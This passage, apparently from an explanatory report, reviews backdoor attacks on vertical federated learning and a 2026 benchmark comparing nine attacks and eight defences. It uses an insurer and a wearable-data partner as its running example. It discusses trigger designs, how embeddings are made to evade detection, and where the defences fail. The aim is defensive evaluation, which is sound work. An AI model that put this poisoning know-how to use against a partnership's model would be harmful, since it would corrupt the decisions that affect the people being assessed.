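UBD assumes a single target class. If the wearable firm planted one trigger for "low risk" and another for "medium risk", UBD would identify only the class with the higher rate, and the retraining would not directly address the other trigger. Zhao and colleagues therefore consider UBD incompatible with attacks on several classes, which they expect from a realistic attacker. UBD also selects a target class when there is no attack, because some class always has the highest rate. The active party would then train the top model to ignore an ordinary difference between customers.

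### What the defences assume about the attacker

ProtoGuard-SL depends on most samples in each class being honest, and UBD depends on poisoned samples forming the smaller cluster. Both conditions can fail even when the overall poisoning rate is low. If the target class contains 2% of the insurer's customers, an attacker who poisons 1% of all customers can put triggers on half of that class. The class median may then reflect the trigger, and the smaller cluster may be the honest one. SecureSplit needs an honest majority only in the whole dataset. However, Dou and colleagues tested poisoning rates of up to 10%, and 10% of CIFAR-10 is as many images as the target class contains. If an attacker poisoned only that class at that rate, a filter that caught every poisoned embedding would leave no examples from which to learn the class.

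FILTER can tolerate many poisoned samples in a class as long as the old top model has learned the trigger well. It therefore works best against strong backdoors, and a weak or inconsistent one may pass its loss-based filter. Even a backdoor with a mediocre success rate can be useful to an attacker who needs only a few applications accepted.

The researchers also had attacks to test against when they chose the settings for all four defences. Increasing FILTER's initial share of samples from 15% to 20% raised the ASR of BadVFL (Naseri) on CIFAR-10 from 23% to 35%. Chen and colleagues used different learning rates for different datasets, from 0.001 to 0.1. An insurer can measure how a setting affects accuracy on clean customer records, but not how it affects an attack the insurer has never seen. It could test known attacks on a trial model, but settings that stop those may not stop a new one.

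The four papers do not compare their methods with one another, and their results are hard to rank because their tests differ. For example, VILLAIN had an ASR of 17% against VFLIP on CIFAR-10 in Dou and colleagues' tests, but 35% in ProtoGuard-SL's tests, which used five times the poisoning rate and a trigger a quarter as strong. Zhao and colleagues' benchmark includes UBD but not FILTER, SecureSplit or ProtoGuard-SL.

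## August 2026: Attacks and defences retested under the same conditions

Almost every attack and defence described so far did well in its inventors' own tests. Those tests used different networks, learning rates, poisoning rates and definitions of success, so an insurer could not use them to decide which attacks to guard against or which defence to adopt. In August 2026, Zhao and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong published what they believe is the first comparison of VFL backdoor attacks under one set of conditions. They tested nine attacks and eight defences in a benchmark they wrote, called BVBench. The earlier VFLAIR benchmark by Zou and colleagues included only one targeted backdoor attack. Zhao and colleagues conclude that most of the methods are "far less practical than previously reported". Their figures support this for most of the attacks, but some of the results can be interpreted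 differently.

### Shared settings and more realistic data

BVBench trains every model for 50 passes through the data, using the Adam optimiser, a learning rate of 0.001 and a two-layer top model. In the original experiments, learning rates ranged from 0.001 to 0.1, and some researchers used a different optimiser. Zhao and colleagues found that changing the optimiser or network depth could favour one method over another, so some reported improvements may come from the test setup.

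They also object that researchers usually create a VFL dataset by dividing up an ordinary one, such as CIFAR-10, which leaves the parties' features strongly correlated. In *VertiBench*, Wu, Hou and He (2023) estimated that the parties' features in the few real VFL datasets are only weakly correlated. An activity record, for example, probably reveals much less about a blood test than the left half of a photograph reveals about the right half.

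BVBench keeps CIFAR-10 to check its versions of the attacks and adds five datasets with more natural divisions of features. Satellite, Vehicle and NUS-WIDE come from VertiBench, while KUHAR and PTB-XL come from *MARS-VFL*, a 2025 benchmark.

| Dataset | Data | Parties | Classes | Samples | ASR without a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, divided artificially | 2 | 10 | 60,000 | 10.0% |
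| Satellite | Images of one place from 16 satellite visits | 16 | 4 | 3,927 | 25.0% |
| KUHAR | Motion-sensor readings of human activities | 2 | 18 | 20,750 | 5.6% |
| PTB-XL | Heart recordings with tabular data | 3 | 5 | 16,244 | 20.0% |
| Vehicle | Sensor readings of passing vehicles | 2 | 3 | 78,823 | 33.3% |
| NUS-WIDE | Five sets of features from web images | 5 | 2 | 269,648 | 50.0% |

These divisions still don't closely resemble a real partnership, such as one between an insurer and a clinic. Wu, Hou and He made Satellite a sixteen-party dataset by assuming that a different organisation carried out each visit. The five parties in NUS-WIDE hold different numerical descriptions of the same picture. Real VFL data are confidential, and Wu and colleagues' 2025 survey found few deployments that could supply them, so it is hard to check how typical the five datasets are.

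### Reading the attack success rate

The last column of the table follows from how Zhao and colleagues calculate the attack success rate (ASR). Their average includes the target class, so even a perfect model with no backdoor has an ASR of $1/C$ for $C$ classes.

To compare datasets, the reader can remove this floor:

$$\text{adjusted ASR} = \frac{\text{ASR} - 1/C}{1 - 1/C}$$

The adjusted rate is 0% for the perfect model and 100% for a trigger that always works. It equals the average success rate on the other classes if the model still recognises every member of the target class. The adjustment can reverse a ranking. The He attack, which replaces the attacker's whole embedding, has a higher ASR on NUS-WIDE (82.04%) than on KUHAR (72.11%), but its adjusted rate is lower on NUS-WIDE (64.1%) than on KUHAR (70.5%).

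The table gives the unadjusted rates, with the floor in the first row.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Satellite | KUHAR | PTB-XL | Vehicle | NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 10.00% | 25.00% | 5.56% | 20.00% | 33.33% | 50.00% |
| He attack | 88.04% | 100.00% | 72.11% | 98.84% | 87.61% | 82.04% |
| LMP | 92.04% | 69.35% | 36.36% | 58.30% | 96.19% | 99.97% |
| PMP | 49.59% | 29.84% | 42.46% | 32.89% | 90.60% | 94.30% |
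| HijackVFL | 64.12% | 38.93% | 7.82% | 28.75% | 89.56% | 96.30% |
| VILLAIN | 9.99% | 15.10% | 0.04% | 26.34% | 40.87% | 55.27% |
| BadVFL (Xuan) | 57.19% | 26.23% | 6.76% | 73.60% | 93.27% | 99.15% |
| LFBA | 26.33% | 21.08% | 7.86% | 78.37% | 95.06% | 98.36% |
| BadVFL (Naseri) | 15.49% | 7.92% | 5.31% | 20.38% | 36.64% | 49.86% |
| BAEVFL | 68.11% | 27.52% | 5.56% | 27.85% | 33.33% | 69.95% |

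Many of these attacks scored no higher than a model without a backdoor would, including VILLAIN on CIFAR-10 (9.99%) and BadVFL (Naseri) on NUS-WIDE (49.86%). On KUHAR, only the three attacks that overwrite embeddings with a vector suited to the target class (the He attack, LMP and PMP) clearly worked. BadVFL (Xuan) and LFBA, which put their triggers in the input data, succeeded on Vehicle, NUS-WIDE and PTB-XL but failed on Satellite and KUHAR.

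Zhao and colleagues write that no attack performs strongly across all six datasets. The He attack comes close, with an adjusted ASR of at least 64% on each. Its results are broadly in line with the success rates of up to 94% that He and colleagues had reported. The nine attacks do poorly on average, but that is no reassurance to an insurer about this one.

Several attacks also damaged the model's ordinary performance, measured by macro-F1, far more on the new datasets than on CIFAR-10. VILLAIN lowered macro-F1 from 62.93% to 12.43% on KUHAR and from 43.93% to 26.15% on PTB-XL. BadVFL (Naseri) lowered it from 66.76% to 53.37% on Satellite. An insurer that had an earlier model for comparison would notice falls this large. The damage may also explain why some rates lie below the floor, since a damaged model can stop recognising even genuine members of the target class.

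### What makes the same attack succeed or fail

Satellite's largest class contains 61.3% of its samples and its smallest 4.8%. Almost all the attacks had their highest success rate when the target was the largest class. One likely reason is that an attacker who poisons only target-class samples has more samples to poison. When the correct class is unclear, a model also tends to predict the class that was most common in its training data.

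The imbalance grew worse when Zhao and colleagues had each attack target all the classes at once, with a separate trigger for each. The attacker knew the same total number of labels, and so fewer per class. The He attack then succeeded 100% of the time for the largest class and never for the others. Its average success rate was 25%, the same as the floor. A defender who looked only at the average would conclude that there was no backdoor, yet the attacker could move anyone into the largest class. In insurance, the largest class is often "ordinary risk", and a high-risk applicant would benefit from being placed there.

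To study errors in the attacker's labels, Zhao and colleagues gave LFBA labels of varying quality. On Vehicle, lowering the quality by 20% could reduce the ASR by more than 25%. On Satellite, LFBA failed even with perfect labels, so poor label inference cannot be the only obstacle there. LFBA's own label inference worked well on Vehicle but failed on Satellite and PTB-XL. The failure on PTB-XL seems inconsistent with LFBA's ASR of 78.37% on that dataset, one of its better results.

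The result can also depend on when training stops. In one run on Vehicle, BAEVFL's ASR fell from 100% to 0% between two consecutive passes through the data, and was back at 100% two passes later. Other random seeds gave different curves. This casts doubt on BAEVFL's score of exactly 33.33% on Vehicle, which looks like the result of a harmless trigger. A trigger that sent every sample to the same class, regardless of the attacker's target, would have the same average, because it would succeed 100% of the time for one target and 0% for the other two.

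Zhao and colleagues found that embedding triggers beat input triggers on Satellite, whatever the number of parties, but this does not quite fit their main results. Three input attacks scored close to the 25% floor, and VILLAIN, which writes its trigger into the embedding, scored lower than all of them. The advantage of embedding triggers on Satellite comes mainly from the He attack and LMP.

When two parties in NUS-WIDE attacked together, their ASR was much higher than a single attacker's if they aimed at the same class, but they interfered with each other if they aimed at different classes. This interference arises partly because NUS-WIDE has only two classes. If both triggers are present on the same samples, every success for one attacker is a failure for the other, so their ASRs add up to 100%.

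### Effective attacks are easy to detect

Zhao and colleagues measure how normal an embedding looks by the size of its largest entry, ignoring the sign. Call this number $r$. The cumulative distribution function, or CDF, gives the share of the party's training embeddings whose largest entry is no bigger than $r$. The stealth score is

$$S = \min\bigl(1,\; 2\,(1 - \text{CDF}(r))\bigr)$$

Suppose the wearable firm sends the genuine embedding (2.1, 0.8, 1.5, 1.9, 0.3, 0.6) for one applicant and the trigger vector (3.0, 0.6, 2.8, 0.4, 1.2, 0.2) for another. The genuine embedding's largest entry is 2.1. If 60% of the firm's training embeddings have a largest entry of 2.1 or less, it scores 2 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.8. The trigger's largest entry is 3.0, and if 99% of the training embeddings have a largest entry of 3.0 or less, it scores 2 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.02. An embedding whose largest entry is at or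 below the median gets the full score of 1, because the score falls only for unusually large values.

The researchers then used ROC-AUC to measure how well the score separates malicious embeddings from clean ones. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious embedding looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 means the score is no better than guessing. The value was close to 1.0 for attacks with a high ASR and about 0.6 to 0.7 for attacks with an ASR below 20%.

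During training, the insurer can compare each embedding with others of the same class. A new applicant has no label, so the insurer has to compare the embedding with those of all classes together. The two versions of this check gave very similar results, with a correlation of up to 0.98 between their ROC-AUC values. This simple check could therefore be useful in deployment.

However, the finding applies to attacks that rely on large embedding entries. A replayed embedding from a real low-risk customer has an ordinary largest entry and would pass. In *Silent Poisoning*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) claim high success rates for two attacks that are hard to detect, one in the input data and one in the embedding. They designed both to keep the embeddings statistically consistent with honest ones, by their own measure. BVBench does not include these attacks, so their claim and Zhao and colleagues'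 finding have not been tested together.

### Defences that lower the success rate but give the wrong answer

A defence can prevent the attacker's chosen answer without restoring the correct one. Suppose 100 high-risk applicants carry a trigger meant to make the model output "low risk", and it works for 90 of them. A defence reduces this to 10, but the model now classifies 80 of the others as "medium risk". The attack success rate has fallen by 80 points, but the insurer still gets the right answer for only 10 applicants. Zhao and colleagues therefore report utility recovery, the macro-F1 of the defended model on triggered samples. Ideally, it should be about as high as main-task accuracy.

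Each cell below lists main-task accuracy (again as macro-F1), ASR and utility recovery, in that order and in per cent. ASR and utility recovery are averages over all nine attacks and all target classes.

| Defence | Satellite | KUHAR | PTB-XL | Vehicle | NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 / 37.3 / 48.2 | 62.8 / 20.5 / 27.2 | 41.9 / 49.5 / 27.8 | 83.7 / 73.7 / 35.7 | 78.1 / 82.8 / 49.4 |
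| VFLIP | 18.7 / 30.6 / 17.6 | 0.3 / 6.2 / 0.3 | 5.1 / 24.4 / 6.8 | 22.4 / 33.6 / 21.3 | 41.9 / 50.0 / 41.9 |
| VFLMonitor | 56.2 / 30.7 / 49.8 | 26.2 / 7.1 / 16.2 | 25.4 / 25.5 / 18.6 | 62.5 / 29.0 / 31.8 | 76.7 / 60.1 / 73.2 |
| UBD | 66.1 / 36.3 / 41.9 | 50.6 / 21.5 / 28.5 | 39.5 / 50.0 / 23.6 | 83.1 / 72.1 / 31.6 | 76.9 / 72.5 / 59.0 |
| GBD | 60.9 / 21.2 / 43.2 | 60.0 / 15.2 / 26.0 | 40.5 / 30.1 / 26.3 | 81.1 / 37.6 / 32.1 | 74.0 / 71.8 / 47.9 |
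| Gradient pruning | 60.3 / 34.6 / 47.8 | 58.9 / 20.1 / 27.3 | 35.6 / 39.3 / 28.0 | 84.7 / 67.3 / 39.7 | 78.7 / 79.1 / 53.2 |
| Gradient noise | 41.0 / 33.6 / 32.4 | 40.9 / 15.7 / 22.2 | 14.2 / 24.4 / 13.5 | 82.7 / 57.2 / 53.7 | 75.9 / 54.4 / 71.6 |
| Embedding normalisation | 54.7 / 32.9 / 44.9 | 57.5 / 13.6 / 37.2 | 42.6 / 48.2 / 29.9 | 84.7 / 73.8 / 42.5 | 76.7 / 54.0 / 68.3 |
| Embedding dropout | 68.1 / 35.8 / 49.1 | 27.0 / 17.2 / 17.9 | 47.0 / 44.8 / 34.6 | 84.6 / 75.4 / 42.0 | 78.7 / 78.4 / 54.8 |

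VFLIP, which predicts each party's embedding from the others', has the lowest ASR on KUHAR. It reduces the average from 20.48% to 6.18%, close to the floor of 5.56%, but does so by making the model useless, with main-task accuracy falling from 62.81% to 0.31%. A model that assigned every sample to one of eighteen equally common classes would score about 0.6%.

The results on the other datasets are similar. On NUS-WIDE, VFLIP's accuracy is 41.94% on both clean and triggered samples, and its ASR is exactly 50.00%, as one would expect from a model that always gives the same answer. On Satellite, VFLIP's macro-F1 is 18.73%, close to the 19.0% that a model would get by always choosing the largest class. This also suggests a simpler explanation for Zhao and colleagues' finding that VFLIP cut the ASR to below 10% for three of Satellite's classes but strengthened attacks on the largest one. A model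 that puts nearly every sample in the largest class would show this pattern with or without a trigger.

A combined score can expose such a failure. Using Zou and colleagues' formula from VFLAIR, with macro-F1 in place of accuracy, VFLIP scores 0.69 on KUHAR, compared with 0.87 for no defence. But the formula does not measure whether the model classifies triggered samples correctly.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that no defence brings utility recovery close to main-task accuracy. This is too harsh for NUS-WIDE, where VFLMonitor had a utility recovery of 73.24% and a main-task accuracy of 76.74%, and gradient noise had 71.56% and 75.93%. The ASR with gradient noise was 54.42%, only 4.42 points above the floor of 50%. The same noise also raised utility recovery on Vehicle from 35.66% to 53.69% while lowering accuracy by one point. But it ruined the model on PTB-XL and lowered accuracy by more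 than 20 points on Satellite and KUHAR.

On the remaining datasets, their conclusion holds. GBD preserves accuracy well and lowers the ASR, but it only flags suspicious samples, and its utility recovery is about the same as without a defence, or slightly lower. UBD, which reconstructs the trigger and retrains the top model, barely changes the ASR except on NUS-WIDE. The low recovery on KUHAR also shows that failed attacks can do harm. Most attacks on KUHAR almost never produced the chosen class, yet macro-F1 on triggered samples averaged only 27.20% without a defence. Either the triggers pushed samples into a third class or the poisoning had already damaged the model.

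The defences brought little improvement against two attackers with the same target. When the attackers had different targets, VFLIP could stop one and thereby help the other.

### How much does the attacker know?

Zhao and colleagues propose a threat model (assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do) in which the attacker knows neither the labels nor the number or meaning of the classes, since the active party need not disclose anything about the task. Their strongest claim, which does not depend on these measurements, is that none of the existing attacks is feasible under this model.

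Liu, Lou and colleagues disagree, arguing that partners typically share a few training examples and that an attacker can also buy labelled data or find it in public sources. Before either paper appeared, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) had objected in *A Practical Clean-Label Backdoor Attack with Limited Information in Vertical Federated Learning* that label inference needs additional information that attackers do not readily have in practice. According to Liu, Lou and colleagues, the attack in that paper still trains its trigger on a minimal set of labelled samples.

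Neither side supports its view with evidence from actual partnerships. An attacker can also get labels from outside the partnership, for example when a borrower's default becomes public. Zhao and colleagues' own realistic attacker depends on outside information too. It plants a trigger for every group of samples and tests the triggers after deployment, but a passive party does not see the predictions, so it would need someone to apply for insurance and tell it the outcome.

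The dispute matters less to an insurer than to the research field, because the insurer knows what it has told its partners. Withholding the task and all example labels would make an attack harder, but the insurer would be unwise to rely on that secrecy alone. Zhao and colleagues mostly kept each attack's original settings, so their ASR table presumably covers attackers who have the knowledge each attack requires. If the wearable firm obtains a few labels, the relevant results are those for the He attack.

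The researchers hold defenders to an equally strict standard, which also bars them from knowing the number of attackers or target classes. All four VFL-specific defences they tested violate this standard because they rely on clean reference embeddings.

### Weak points of the benchmark

Some published methods had different settings for different datasets, but none for the new datasets. For these methods, Zhao and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 settings on every dataset. Where a paper gave no setting, they searched for the best value on CIFAR-10 and kept it. This is a fair way to test defences, because a defender cannot tune a defence against an unknown attack. But a poor result on KUHAR may reflect an unsuitable setting rather than a flaw in the method.

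VFLIP's collapse may be such a case. In tests by Cho and colleagues, who designed it, VFLIP reduced accuracy by at most 3 points with one attacker on any dataset, including a version of NUS-WIDE. Weak correlation between the parties' features would make it harder to predict one embedding from another, but a model that gives the same answer for every sample looks more like a failure of training or tuning. In the benchmark, VFLIP detected attacks well on Vehicle but its accuracy was only 22.44%, so the fault there seems to be in its reconstruction of the embeddings.

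VILLAIN failed on CIFAR-10, where its inventors had reported 98.68% success, so tuning on that dataset cannot explain the failure. The trigger can work, since Hu and colleagues measured 91.0% and Cho and colleagues up to 99.84% when the attacker already knew the labels. In the benchmark, VILLAIN has to infer the labels from gradients, and this step may work less well under the shared settings, as it probably did in Liu, Lou and colleagues' tests.

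More than half of the methods had no official code, so Zhao and colleagues wrote their own versions. When a version did not match the published results, they asked the original researchers for help, but they do not report which discrepancies remained. Their main results are single numbers with no measure of spread, although they recommend that others report the mean and variance over several seeds. Chance can especially affect the results on Satellite, because its smallest class has about 38 test images in VertiBench's division of the data, and each image counts for roughly two thirds of a percentage point in the ASR.

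One row of the defence results is described as accuracy averaged over the nine attacks, but it lists 62.81% for KUHAR, whose average under those attacks is 46.4%. The row's figures probably come from models trained without an attack, so they would not show any damage that poisoning does to a defended model.

BVBench leaves out FILTER, SecureSplit and ProtoGuard-SL, so its finding that no defence succeeds does not cover them. It also omits the triggerless attack and the cooperative attack by Lee and colleagues. No published reply or independent replication was apparent by early October 2026, about two months after the study appeared.

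### What a defender should measure

Zhao and colleagues advise practitioners to rely on BVBench results instead of the figures in separate papers. Their list of what to measure is more useful to an insurer than their rankings, because attacks and defences behaved so differently across datasets. The insurer can do much of the testing on its own data. It already receives every partner's embeddings, so it can write triggers into a stored copy and train a trial top model on that copy. This is only an approximation, because the partners' bottom models do not adjust to the changes. Testing triggers in the input data would need a partner's help.

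Before it trusts a system, the insurer should:

1. **Measure the floor.** Send the false embeddings to a model trained without poisoning, and leave target-class samples out of the count. A filter for training data will not prevent any success that this test shows.
2. **Record every combination of true class and target class.** An average can hide a trigger that always works for the largest class.
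3. **Count correct answers on triggered samples**, alongside macro-F1 on clean ones. Compare both with a model that always chooses the most common class.
4. **Repeat the tests** with several random seeds and at several points late in training, and plan for the worst result.
5. **Vary the attacker's knowledge and allies**, from no labels to all of them and from one dishonest partner to several with the same target.
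6. **Fix the defence's settings before adding any attack.** Then test an attacker who knows the defence and keeps its embeddings within the normal range.
7. **Measure the running costs**, including computing time and false alarms.

False alarms increase with the number of partners. If a check wrongly flags 1% of each partner's honest embeddings, and the errors are independent, an insurer with two partners will flag about 2% of its honest applicants, and one with sixteen will flag about 15%.
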